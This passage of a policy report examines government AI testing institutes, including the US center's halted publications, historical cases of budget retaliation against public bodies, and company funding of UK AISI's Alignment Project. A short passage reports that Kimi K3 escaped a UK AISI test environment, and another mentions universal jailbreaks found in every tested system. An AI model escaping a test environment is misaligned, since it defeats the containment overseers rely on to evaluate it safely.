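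No reply to Budd or Khanna is publicly known. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained that the Commerce Department had not formally answered any of her oversight requests "in nearly two years" and gave it until 6 November to respond (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). Her press release does not mention the center, but her complaint suggests that the department was ignoring opposition members in general. Its silence on Khanna's questions is therefore weak evidence that it had something particular to hide about AI testing.

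Lofgren and Khanna could not force an answer, because members of the minority cannot issue subpoenas on their own. When Democrats take over the committees in January 2027, the new chairs will be able to demand the June instruction and question the officials behind it. The White House could still withhold some documents by claiming executive privilege, the president's right to keep certain advice confidential.

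### Why publication may have stopped

Security concerns offer some justification for withholding results. The June order directs the Treasury secretary, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency to create a classified benchmark for models' cyber skills. According to Budd's letter, the order also lets the NSA director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. A center that published its own scores in the meantime could reveal what the classified test would measure and tell foreign governments which model was best at breaking into computers.

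Security does not require withholding all test results. The Kimi K3 assessment gives scores for advanced attacks but leaves out the working exploits, and the 2024 reports did much the same. The halt was reportedly meant to last while officials carried out the order. The White House finished its testing framework in August, but the center had still not resumed regular publication in November. Officials may have more of the order to carry out, but they have not said so.

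The vacant director's post is an even weaker explanation. Chris Fall was still director when the halt began in June, and the center's fast, detailed assessment of Kimi K3 came out three days after Axios reported his resignation. Not having a permanent director probably does make it harder for the center to win an argument with the White House.

The center may say little about models it tests before release because of developers' confidentiality. But confidentiality cannot explain why officials halted all model assessments, including those of downloadable Chinese models. There is also no sign that developers asked for the halt, and OpenAI was urging the administration at the time to preserve the center's role.

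A struggle for control best explains the timing, since some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and publication was the center's most visible independent activity. But the evidence comes from unnamed people, some of whom were on the losing side. Cairncross may also have believed that the center was releasing sensitive information. The White House could settle much of the question by publishing the instruction with any classified passages removed.

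### Britain's record, and the harder test

UK AISI has grown more open about individual models. In May 2024 it published its first results, on five models that it identified by color instead of name. In April 2026 it published findings on Anthropic's Mythos and named the model. That July it published cyber results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it had picked as likely leaders among downloadable models, and announced that it would test Kimi K3 in the same way once Moonshot released it. Announcing a test in advance makes it easier for outsiders to notice if the results are not published.

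Some of the institute's findings are unwelcome to developers. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it said it had found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. It also let a reporter watch its staff break a chatbot's safeguards. Developers kept working with the institute afterwards, which suggests that it can be open about such weaknesses without losing access.

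A British public body can criticize a foreign company more easily than it can criticize the British government. UK AISI is not known to have published a finding critical of the government, such as one showing that an AI tool in use across government was unsafe or that ministers had exaggerated the protection that voluntary testing gives. The closest it has come is exposing flaws in models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with which ministers signed partnership agreements in 2025. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, publicly criticized the breakup of DSIT, but that was an opinion about staffing, not a test result.

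The lack of a published finding that hurt a minister does not prove that anyone suppressed one. The institute's job is to test frontier models, so it may seldom have reason to examine government policy. Still, its long list of publications does not show that it could publish such a finding.

An incident in August 2026 was awkward for the institute. Frontier Security, an American company, disclosed that Kimi K3 had escaped from a UK AISI test environment, though the model had not attacked other organizations' websites. The institute did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's article, *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*. Because an outsider reported the problem first, the episode does not show how the institute handles its own failures that nobody else knows about.

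NIST finished a report near the end of President Biden's term that found weaknesses in its own guidance on AI risks, but did not release it, reportedly because it might conflict with the incoming administration's policy (MPost, *NIST’s Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change*, 2025). The report covered an exercise that NIST ran with the evaluation company Humane Intelligence in October 2024. Researchers at a conference in Arlington, Virginia, spent two days attacking several AI systems, including Meta's Llama, and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave. The account is secondhand, and a NIST program other than the US AISI ran the exercise. If it is accurate, officials withheld the report because they expected political disapproval, possibly without being ordered to.

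The center may soon face a similar choice, because it helps evaluate AI systems that federal agencies buy through a service called USAi. If the center finds a serious weakness in a product that agencies already use, publishing the result would embarrass both the seller and the government.

### What silence can mean

When an institute publishes nothing about a model, outsiders usually cannot tell whether the institute did not test it, the tests found nothing serious, or someone withheld the result. The US center's public reports, for example, cover only a few of its evaluations.

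An institute may publish no results for several reasons. UK AISI could not test some new American models in 2026 because the Trump administration had blocked its access. It tested downloadable models internally in 2025 but did not cite the results publicly until July 2026, so its earlier silence did not mean that it had no data. NIST withheld findings from the Arlington exercise. Tests that found nothing are the hardest to document, because institutes and journalists have little reason to announce them.

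People can infer more from an institute's silence about a model if it has usually published the problems it finds. Suppose that 30 of every 100 models it tests have a serious weakness, and that it publishes 90% of those findings but never reports clean results. It would publish 27 reports and say nothing about the other 73 models, three of which would have a serious weakness. Someone who knew that the institute had tested a particular model could take its silence as a fairly good sign, because the chance of a hidden problem would be about 4%. If the institute published nothing, the chance would remain 30%.

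Outsiders can make even that calculation only if they know which models the institute has tested. Anthropic's system card does not mention the US center's apparent test of Mythos or Fable. The center may have found nothing, reported its findings in secret or given Anthropic results that the company left out. Even without results, a public list of completed tests would show which models the center had examined.

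## When public bodies lose money after unwelcome findings

Legislatures and governments have cut the budgets of public bodies that reported unwelcome findings, and in a few cases the cut was almost certainly a punishment. No documented case involves an AI testing institute. The best evidence comes from medicine, gun research, budget forecasting and public auditing.

Funding retaliation means cutting a public body's funding, or threatening to, because it reported something unwelcome. Politicians seldom admit this motive, so outsiders usually have to infer it from the circumstances.

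### Four questions to ask about a cut

1. Did the cut follow the finding?
2. Was it larger than the cuts to similar bodies?
3. Did the people who made it state their motive?
4. Does another explanation fit as well?

The timing of a budget cut can rule out retaliation but can't prove it. GAO, Congress's auditor, publishes hundreds of reports a year, so any cut to its budget will come soon after a finding that somebody disliked. Comparing the cut with those at similar bodies is more informative, because general austerity should affect all of them.

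Politicians who cut a research budget usually call the research biased or wasteful, and some of them believe it, so their motives are hard to judge from what they say. One sign of good faith is asking for an independent review of the disputed work before removing the money.

The table shows the budgets in the main cases.

| Body | Before | After | Change | Similar bodies at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
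| US health research agency (AHCPR) | About $159 million (fiscal 1995) | About $125 million (fiscal 1996) | −21% | National Institutes of Health: about +6% |
| US firearm-injury research | $2.6 million (1996) | Congress moved the same sum to brain injury research | Up to −100% | Other injury research kept its funding |
| Hungary's Fiscal Council | 835 million forints | 10 million forints | −99% | No comparable figures |
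| GAO, House proposal | $811.9 million (fiscal 2025) | $415.4 million (fiscal 2026) | −49% | Library of Congress: −10%; Congressional Budget Office: +3% |
| GAO, final law | $811.9 million (fiscal 2025) | $811.9 million (fiscal 2026) | 0% | Library of Congress: 0%; Congressional Budget Office: +7% |
| Office of Technology Assessment | About $22 million (fiscal 1995) | Closed | −100% | GAO: about −25% over two years |

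### The back-pain guideline

The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) was created in 1989, under the first President Bush, to find out which medical treatments work, according to The Incidental Economist's *The strange tale of back pain and AHCPR*. In December 1994 it released advice on acute back pain. Its announcement, *New Practice Guidelines for Acute Low Back Problems* (1994), recommended nonprescription painkillers and mild exercise for most patients, since most acute back problems go away.

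The guideline did not bind doctors or insurers. But if Medicare, the federal health program for older people, had stopped paying for some operations because of the agency's work, private insurers would probably have followed. Many surgeons wrote to Congress to say that the expert panel was biased. One of them founded a patients' organization that lobbied against the entire agency, and a manufacturer of screws for spinal surgery sued to block publication.

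Richard Deyo, a doctor who had worked on the guideline, later said its conclusion about spinal fusion, an operation that joins vertebrae, had provoked the letter-writing campaign. The panel saw little place for fusion in treating acute back pain. Deyo blamed the campaign for the end of the agency's guideline work, according to Dynamic Chiropractic's *AHCPR Low Back Guideline Is Obsolete, Says Richard Deyo, MD*.

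Republicans had won both chambers of Congress a month before the back-pain guideline came out. In 1995 the House budget plan proposed abolishing the agency. It survived, but lost about a fifth of its budget in fiscal 1996. The same newspaper's *AHCPR Undergoes Reconstructive Surgery* overstated the cut as half. In April 1996, 16 months after the guideline came out, the agency announced it would stop writing guidelines.

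The timing is consistent with retaliation, and so is the fact that the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the much larger medical research agency, rose. The surgeons' motive was clear, but the legislators' motive is less clear because the plan to abolish AHCPR was part of a wider attempt to shrink the government. The same House plan would have abolished the Commerce Department, which had no dispute with the surgeons. Some Republicans also associated AHCPR with President Clinton's failed health reform.

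The guideline alone therefore probably didn't put the agency on the list of targets. But it gave the agency organized opponents when it most needed support, and it explains why the agency gave up guidelines in particular. Congress later increased the agency's budget, which by fiscal 1999 was above its 1995 level. That year Congress also renamed it the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, dropping the word "policy".

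The agency is under threat again, this time from the executive branch. According to Common Dreams' *Trump Illegally Withheld Lifesaving Health Research Funds*, GAO found in autumn 2026 that the health department had illegally withheld $78 million of the agency's research grants the year before. Most of the agency's staff have gone, also according to the article. No particular finding seems to have prompted this, so the cause looks like general hostility to the agency's work.

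### Firearm research and the Dickey Amendment

The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) funded a study, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1993, that found a higher risk of homicide in homes with guns. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the main lobby for gun owners, then campaigned against what it called "anti-gun propaganda" at the CDC's injury center, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How the NRA Suppressed Gun Violence Research*. Arthur Kellermann, who led the study, remembered an NRA official sending him a note saying that he now had his own file at NRA headquarters.

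Representative Jay Dickey, an Arkansas Republican who called himself the NRA's "point man", added a sentence to a 1996 spending bill. The sentence barred the CDC from using injury-prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control". The amendment came with a $2.6 million cut, exactly what the CDC had been spending on gun research each year, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Omnibus Federal Spending Bill Explicitly OKs Gun Research* (2018).

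The House voted to remove the $2.6 million, and the Senate later restored it but reserved it for brain injuries. Two partly correct accounts differ on whether the CDC as a whole lost this money. Good Morning America describes it as redirected within the agency, while APPD's *The Dickey Amendment*, a handout for doctors, says it went to research on traumatic brain injury.

This is the strongest American case because the amount cut matched, to the dollar, the amount spent on the research that drew objections. General austerity doesn't produce such a match, and Congress saved nothing in the end. The amendment's supporters could answer that they objected to advocacy with public money. If so, the new sentence in the law already dealt with that, so there was no need to take the research money as well.

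The amendment's effects took longer to appear than is usually reported. Mark Rosenberg, who ran the CDC's injury center, told PolitiFact in *Spending bill's gun research line* that many people in 1996 saw the amendment as a compromise. It gave nervous legislators political cover to keep funding the rest of the center, which the NRA had wanted to close. The CDC kept funding some gun studies for a while, and the funding collapsed only after Rosenberg lost his job in 1999.

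The law did not ban gun research, but the CDC mostly avoided it because nobody could say which studies would count as advocacy, and a wrong guess could cost the injury center far more than $2.6 million. Rosenberg described the message as "If you do research on guns, we can make your life miserable."

President Obama directed the CDC to study gun violence in 2013, but Congress still set aside no money for it, according to WABE's *After Two Decades, Congress To Resume Gun Violence Research Funding*. In 2018 Congress stated explicitly that the CDC could do such research. In December 2019 negotiators agreed on $25 million to fund it, according to KFF Health News' *Congress To Fund Gun Violence Research For The First Time Since 1990s*. Before he died in 2017, Dickey had changed his mind, become friends with Rosenberg and joined him in arguing for the research to resume.

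### Hungary's Fiscal Council

A fiscal council is a public body that checks whether a government's budget is realistic. Hungary set one up under a 2008 law, with three members and several dozen analysts. The economist György Kopits headed it.

Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won a two-thirds majority in parliament in April 2010. On 8 November, Hungary's Fiscal Council reported that the new government's draft budget for 2011 didn't show in enough detail how the government had reached its main figures, according to MTI's *Fiscal Council says 2011 budget lacks transparency* (2010). For example, wage spending didn't fall in the draft, although the government's own economic assumptions implied that it should. The Council's criticism was limited, and it still expected the deficit to fall.

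Kopits also drew attention to a clause on the government's special "crisis taxes". The clause seemed inconsistent with what the government had announced, since Orbán had said the taxes would last until January 2013. The Council's budget then fell from 835 million forints to 10 million, or about $49,000, according to WordDisk's *Fiscal council of Hungary*. News agencies covered what happened to the Council, but the exact figures are less reliable because WordDisk copies Wikipedia.

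Fidesz legislators replaced Hungary's original Fiscal Council with a board that included the heads of the central bank and the state audit office. The Council's head, Kopits, resigned in February 2011, citing the "evident cessation of trust" in him, according to AP's *Head of Hungary's diluted Fiscal Council resigns*. The economics blog Mainly Macro wrote in *Uncertain times in Hungary* (2012) that the government had "effectively abolished" the Council.

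Saving money is a poor explanation for the cut, which saved about $4 million at the exchange rate implied by the reported figures. That amount made no visible difference to a national budget, and the government could have saved most of it while still leaving the Council a few analysts.

The Hungarian government also questioned the Council's usefulness. In *The black holes of the 2010 budget*, it accused its predecessor of basing that year's budget on unrealistic forecasts, and raised the Council's cost in the same passage. Ministers may have thought that the Council was expensive and had failed to challenge their opponents. This would explain some resentment, but it is a reason to improve the Council, and the government replaced it with one that had almost no staff.

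Hungary still has a Fiscal Council, which describes itself as the same body that has existed since 2009. A 2011 law gave it new tasks. Checking only whether the council survived would miss what happened to it.

### The proposal to halve GAO's budget

By June 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had found at least twice that the Trump administration had illegally withheld money Congress had appropriated. On 22 June House Republicans released a bill that would cut GAO's funding by $396.5 million, to $415.4 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Deep Cuts to GAO Proposed in House Legislative Spending Measure* (2025). MeriTalk reported that GAO's head warned in a letter of "grave, pervasive" effects on its work for Congress.

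The bill would also have stopped GAO from suing the administration over withheld funds unless both chambers of Congress passed a resolution allowing it. This restriction would have saved little or no money and applied only to the work that had angered the White House, so it is better evidence of motive than the funding cut.

David Valadao, the Republican who chaired the subcommittee, presented the bill as part of a general search for savings. He said legislators should "lead by example", according to Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill* (2025). The figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026) don't support that description. The bill would have reduced total spending by $271.9 million, excluding a one-off payment to GAO for disaster audits. GAO's cut was larger than that, so the other bodies in the bill would together have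 gained about $125 million.

The Library of Congress would have lost 10%, but its research service, which advises members of Congress and doesn't rule on withheld funds, would have gained 3.7%.

Tom Cole, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, came closest to giving a reason for singling out GAO. He said there was a sense that it had "not been as responsive as they should be to the majority in this chamber", according to Roll Call's *House appropriators approve Legislative Branch bill with GAO cuts* (2025). He could have meant its rulings or slow answers to Republican requests. The committee's *House Report 119-178* gives no reason for the cut, and it praises GAO's recommendations, which it says could save billions of dollars. Rosa DeLauro, the committee's senior Democrat, said anger over the rulings was the "only plausible explanation".

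House Republicans did not punish every unwelcome finding that month. In early June the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation, had estimated that the president's tax and spending bill would add $2.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. The White House accused the office of bias, yet the House appropriations bill would have raised its budget by 2.9%. GAO may have fared so much worse because a ruling that the president broke the law can end up in court, which is more serious for him than an embarrassing estimate.

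The committee approved the bill 34 to 28. Republicans defeated amendments to restore GAO's money and remove the limit on lawsuits. One amendment would have given GAO another $400 million from money connected with a Boeing 747 that Qatar gave the United States.

The proposal failed in the Senate, whose appropriations committee voted 26 to 1 for a bill that kept GAO at $811.9 million. The final law, signed on 12 November 2025, provided the same amount and left out the limit on lawsuits. GAO still got $122 million less than it had requested.

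House Republicans tried again to cut GAO's funding in May 2026, when their committee approved $611.9 million, about 25% less than the agency had (Bloomberg Government, *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill*, 2026). A Senate Republican draft in November proposed $860 million and dropped the House's renewed limit on lawsuits (Heller, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*, 2026). Neither had become law by early December. If Congress passes another stopgap until March, the incoming Democratic majorities will be able to set the figure (Akin, *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps*, 2026).

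The threats have not visibly changed GAO's rulings. In GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026), published on 29 September, its lawyers reviewed the president's new attempt to cancel spending at the end of the fiscal year. They concluded that he could not withhold the money, more than $800 million, past its expiry date, according to Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*. But nobody outside GAO knows whether it decided against opening other inquiries. GAO has had no permanent head since Gene Dodaro retired in 2025, and Senate Republicans hope to confirm one before they lose their majority. That appointment could affect GAO's work as much as its budget could.

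The House proposal meets most of the criteria for retaliation. It followed the rulings, would have cut GAO far more heavily than similar bodies, and included a clause aimed at the disputed work. However, its backers have not openly said it was retaliation, and neither chamber has been willing to pass it.

### A disputed closure

The Office of Technology Assessment wrote long studies for Congress on scientific and technical questions until Congress closed it in September 1995. It had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of about $22 million. People often cite it as a warning because its work overlaps with AI testing.

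Some people see the closure as punishment for the office's reports in the 1980s, which cast doubt on President Reagan's plan for missile defense in space. The reports angered supporters of the plan, many of them Republicans, and critics accused the office of favoring Democrats. Republicans took control of Congress in 1995 and abolished the office within nine months.

The timing weakens this theory, since the best-known missile defense reports were seven to eleven years old by then. The new majority had also promised to shrink Congress's staff. It cut House committee staff by a third and GAO by about a quarter over two years. Closing one small office was an easy way to show progress. Some members also complained that the studies took too long to be useful for legislation.

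The office also had Republican defenders. Representative Amo Houghton led an attempt to save it, and the House voted to continue its work inside the Library of Congress, but the final law didn't fund this. Old resentment may have cost the office some votes. There is too little evidence to call the closure retaliation for any particular finding, and the ordinary explanation fits at least as well.

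### Canada, Australia and a dismissed statistician

Kevin Page, Canada's first Parliamentary Budget Officer, published an estimate of the cost of the war in Afghanistan during the October 2008 election campaign that was much higher than the government's. The Library of Parliament, which controlled his budget, then held it at C$1.8 million instead of raising it to C$2.8 million as planned. Page was also in a dispute with the library over how independently he could publish, which is a plausible alternative explanation for the freeze. He later got the increase.

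Australia's National Audit Office criticized a sports grants program in January 2020. That September it reported that the government had paid about A$30 million for land near Sydney's new airport that was later valued at A$3 million. The October budget did not include the extra money the auditor-general had asked for, and he planned fewer audits. Critics called the budget decision revenge. However, Australian governments cut most agencies' running costs by a fixed percentage each year, and the office was already short of money before either report.

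On 1 August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Hours earlier, the bureau had reported weak job growth and lowered its figures for the previous two months by 258,000 jobs. Trump claimed without evidence that the numbers were rigged. The timing and motive are plain, but the reprisal was against a person rather than the bureau's budget. Months earlier, the administration had proposed cutting that budget by about 8%, so the proposal can't have been a response to the jobs report. Dismissing an official is also much faster than cutting a budget, which takes months and usually requires a vote.

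### Researchers who changed their work without losing a grant

A threat can change research even when nobody loses money. In *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) studied scientists whose federal health grants had come under attack in Congress, mostly for work on sexual behavior and drug use.

In July 2003, Representative Patrick Toomey proposed canceling five grants from the National Institutes of Health. The House rejected his amendment by two votes. That October, congressional staff accidentally sent the agency a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later claimed to have written the list. Republicans apologized and asked the agency to ignore it, but the agency's director reviewed every grant on the list and defended them all. No researcher lost funding.

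Kempner, a sociologist, interviewed 30 of the researchers two to three years later and used their answers to design a survey. She sent it to all 162 people whose grants had been named, and 82 replied (51%).

| Response to the controversy | Share of the 82 |
|---|---|
| Removed potentially controversial words from later applications | 51% |
| Dropped a study, or did not renew it | 17% |
| Reframed a study to make it less politically sensitive | 7% |
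| Became more likely to seek money elsewhere | 25% |
| Changed career or country | 5% (four people) |
| Felt pride, without anxiety or anger, at being on the list | 10% |

Researchers removed words including "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange". One said, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk.'" Many regarded these changes as cosmetic, and some made them on the advice of the funding agency's staff. But other scientists and the public could no longer find the studies by searching for the obvious terms.

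In the detailed results, 17% of the researchers, or about 14 people, dropped a topic or failed to renew one. The abstract says that a quarter dropped entire topics, but that quarter includes researchers who only reframed their studies.

Only about a third of the researchers thought the controversy had made them less likely to get a grant, though more than half thought the agency had become less willing to fund research on sexual behavior. Kempner attributes this gap to self-censorship, which the researchers expected would keep them fundable. All but eight had already applied to the agency again. Even those who were proud of being attacked changed their applications.

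The survey can't show how common self-censorship was among everyone on the list, because 80 people didn't reply. About 42 people said that they had removed words. The true share would be 26% if none of the 80 had done so and 75% if all of them had. Kempner thought the bias could be in either direction. Three people refused to take part because they feared that Congress might subpoena the data, while eight were enthusiastic.

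Kempner's study also relied on researchers' memories of decisions made years earlier, and it had no comparison group of scientists whose grants had escaped attention. Kempner states that the study can't prove that the controversy caused the changes. She surveyed only people who had already won grants, so she could not count students who chose a safer subject from the start.

University researchers can apply to a foundation or move to another university, while staff at a government testing institute can do neither without leaving. But researchers must compete for each grant, while civil servants keep their salaries after an awkward report. The finding that best applies to institutes is that researchers changed their work even after an attack that failed. An institute's director could do the same after a hostile hearing, and the budget would show no cut.

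### Has it happened to an AI testing institute?

There is no documented case of a government cutting an AI testing institute's budget because of a finding. The White House reportedly removed a director of the US center over his earlier job at Anthropic and halted its public reports, but the same administration asked Congress to increase the center's funding.

The only known cut worth examining as possible retaliation is in Britain's budget plan of October 2025, in which UK AISI's funding fell while that of most similar bodies rose. But no unwelcome finding is known to have preceded the cut, and no minister gave a hostile reason for it. An unusually high first-year budget or neglect explains it better than retaliation does, especially since the government added money a year later.

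The absence of cases in which an AI testing institute lost money after an unwelcome finding is only mildly reassuring. The oldest institutes have been through only a few budget cycles, and their published criticism has mostly concerned companies, so nobody knows how a government would react to a finding that damaged it.

The closest thing to an example is the AI risk report that NIST reportedly shelved before President Trump took office. Some of the researchers Kempner studied similarly dropped studies they thought had become politically unviable.

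The US center would be an easy target for retaliation. Most of the bodies that were cut most deeply were small, and cutting them made no difference to the national budget. GAO, by contrast, is large and works directly for the senators who protected it. The center's $10 million is closer to the sum that Congress took from firearm research, and the executive branch could remove it without a vote in Congress.

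### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

People remember these cases because something dramatic happened. Few people write about a critical report that a legislature disliked but ignored when it set the next budget. Famous cases can therefore show that retaliation is possible and how it works, but not how often unwelcome findings lead to it.

Suppose that public bodies in one country publish 1,000 unwelcome findings in ten years, and that a fifth of such bodies lose some money in any given year for ordinary reasons. About 200 of the findings would then be followed by a cut within a year, even without retaliation. If retaliation caused another ten cuts, only one in 21 of the 210 cuts would be retaliatory, and 1% of unwelcome findings would have led to retaliation. With 100 unwelcome findings instead of 1,000, the same ten retaliatory cuts would make that rate 10%. The number of retaliatory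 cuts is therefore not enough to work out how often unwelcome findings lead to retaliation.

Counts of retaliatory cuts can also miss cases. A minister can punish a body by refusing an increase, delaying a contract or leaving a post empty, none of which looks like a cut. A body may also drop an awkward study out of fear before anyone sees it. Because that leaves no finding or punishment to count, the most intimidated bodies may have the fewest recorded cases.

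A fair estimate of how often public bodies lose money after unwelcome findings would start with all bodies of a given kind, rather than only those involved in known scandals. Researchers could, for instance, record every critical report from national audit offices over 20 years, then compare each office's next budget with the budgets of offices that had published nothing controversial. They could not do this for AI testing institutes yet, because there are only about ten and most are too new.

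## Company and foundation money in government AI safety programs

Companies and foundations pay for some of the AI safety research that governments organize. The main example is UK AISI's Alignment Project, which awarded more than £27 million to over 60 research projects in its first round. OpenAI, whose models UK AISI tests, contributed £5.6 million to the fund. The money goes to outside researchers rather than to UK AISI's testers.

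### How outside money enters a government program

In a pooled program, several funders pay into a shared fund and a single process selects the projects. In a parallel program, funders share a name and a research agenda, but each signs its own grants. Companies can also donate computing time, which costs them less than its list price, or lend staff they continue to pay. Some agencies have a separate charitable foundation that collects donations, so that officials don't have to take money directly from donors.

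The Alignment Project combines several funding arrangements. Canada contributes through a parallel grant. Its AI safety institute pledged C$1 million through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which pays four Canadian teams C$165,000 each for a year, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026). Extending all four grants for a second year would bring the total to C$1.32 million, more than Canada pledged. OpenAI's money goes to the wider project, and the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer it.

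### What the Alignment Project's funders pay

UK AISI launched the project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. The first funders included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the foundation Schmidt Sciences and two British public research agencies, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute and others joined, which brought the total to £27 million.

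| Funder | Published contribution |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6 million ($7.5 million) |
| AWS | Up to £5 million in computing credits |
| Canada | C$1 million (about £0.6 million) |
| UK AISI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and others | No separate figures in the project's announcements |

These amounts come to about £11.2 million, or 41% of the £27 million total, and less if the total excludes the AWS credits. The public therefore cannot tell from the announcements how much of the fund comes from taxpayers and how much from AI companies. The figure of up to $20 million that Schmidt Sciences mentioned when it joined was what the whole coalition planned, not its own donation.

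The first round received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The average award was about £450,000, so OpenAI's contribution would cover about 12 projects.

Even with a larger coalition, the second round did not happen on schedule. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised one for summer 2026. By August, UK AISI said on the project's website, without giving a reason, that a similar program was unlikely that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants (UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*).

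### Who selects the projects

UK AISI runs the competition. Its researchers review short first proposals for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. They then help shortlisted applicants improve their plans. A separate panel assesses the full applications and makes recommendations to a selection board, which decides. The researchers who helped an applicant cannot sit on the panel, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

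In the first round of the Alignment Project, each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria" before the final decision (UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*). Anthropic and AWS were already funders when UK AISI wrote the guidance. The rules don't specify how much a funder's score counts or whether a funder can reject a project. There is no public evidence that either company used its score to favor its own interests.

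OpenAI had less opportunity to influence the first round. It says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not affect selection and only let the fund support more already vetted projects. This is believable because applications had closed five months before OpenAI's announcement. In a future round, however, OpenAI would be a funder from the start.

Companies also have links to the project through its advisers, who "guide the direction and research focus", according to the UK AI Security Institute. One of them, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind, although Google is not on the list of funders. Another, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted months before OpenAI contributed. A third, Yoshua Bengio, founded the nonprofit LawZero, which won a grant. The advisers are not known to have chosen individual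 grants, and it would be hard to find experts without such ties in a field this small. But the ties make it more important to know who scored which application.

The terms of a grant can also matter after selection. Researchers own what they invent, but the project gets a free worldwide license that it can pass on to others. The rules don't cover whether company funders could receive such a license. Limits on publication depend on who pays and on the type of project, so a researcher with a government grant could face different restrictions from one with a private investor in the same program. Businesses that take venture capital through the program may have to protect commercial information.

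### Grants funded by the public alone

UK AISI has run two smaller grant programs with public money. Its Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 with £5 million for work on AI misuse and other security problems, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Its Systemic Safety Grants, run with the state research funder UKRI, fund research on how AI could disrupt services such as hospitals and power grids.

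| Program | Payers | Size of grants | Role of AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Governments, companies, foundations and investors | Usually £50,000 to £1 million | Funders may score applications |
| Challenge Fund | UK AISI | £50,000 to £200,000 | None as funders |
| Systemic Safety Grants | UK AISI and UKRI | About £200,000 | None as funders |

Companies have no vote in the public programs, but these programs offer researchers less money. The largest Challenge Fund grant is a fifth of the Alignment Project's usual maximum. The Challenge Fund accepts only academic and nonprofit applicants, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*, while the Alignment Project is open to businesses.

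Outside money also allows longer projects. UK AISI recommended that Alignment Project teams plan for 4 to 6 months if it funded them directly, and for 6 to 24 months in the program generally. It did not explain the difference, but the British financial year is a likely reason, because a project that began in late November would have had about four months before the year ended on 31 March. If so, company and foundation money let researchers plan longer projects than UK AISI's direct funding did, even though UK AISI had a multi-year settlement.

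Publicly funded research is still open to some outside influence. Ministers can use UK AISI's mandate to steer which subjects public grants support, and a researcher with a Challenge Fund grant may need a company's permission to study an unreleased model.

### What US law allows

A US agency may not add outside money to its appropriation unless a law permits it. If Congress gives an office $10 million and a company adds another $10 million, the office has twice the budget Congress chose. The Miscellaneous Receipts Act therefore requires officials to deposit in the Treasury most of the money they receive, and the agency cannot spend it from there without legal authority. Another law generally forbids federal employees from accepting outside pay for doing their government jobs.

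By law, the commerce secretary may accept gifts that help the department's work, including NIST's. Gifts of money go into a separate Treasury fund, and the secretary decides when to spend them. A company could therefore give money for the US center, but the donation would not free the center from political control, because the secretary also writes the center's mandate.

Outside partners can also contribute through cooperative research agreements, which let a federal laboratory accept money, staff, services and equipment from a partner but not give the partner money in return. The center's consortium of outside organizations used these agreements. In November 2023 NIST asked prospective members to offer expertise, models, data, computing infrastructure or meeting space. A company that sends several engineers to a working group can influence a draft guideline without donating money, while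 a small nonprofit may struggle to send one person.

### The planned award to RAND

In the dispute over RAND, the money would have gone from the government to an outside group. RAND is a nonprofit research organization with long ties to the US military. In 2023 it received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. That autumn, NIST was planning a research partnership with RAND for the new US AISI.

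On 14 December 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee and its subcommittees, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director and asked for a briefing (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023)). They objected that NIST had not announced a competition for the institute's research grants. They also criticized the quality of outside AI safety research, saying groups in the field often "hide behind secrecy", according to Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*.

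The letter did not name RAND as a prospective recipient, but it cited a RAND report on AI and biological risks as an example of work without academic peer review. RAND spokeswoman Erin Dick replied that the committee had misrepresented the organization. NIST said it had made no decisions about awards. Both replies come from a reworded copy of the Politico story, technoartistsnews' *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023).

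The lawmakers were not trying to weaken the institute. Ten weeks later, three of the six asked House appropriators for an additional $10 million for it, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). NIST could have fixed the lack of competition they complained about by inviting applications and publishing the criteria, as UK AISI later did for the Alignment Project.

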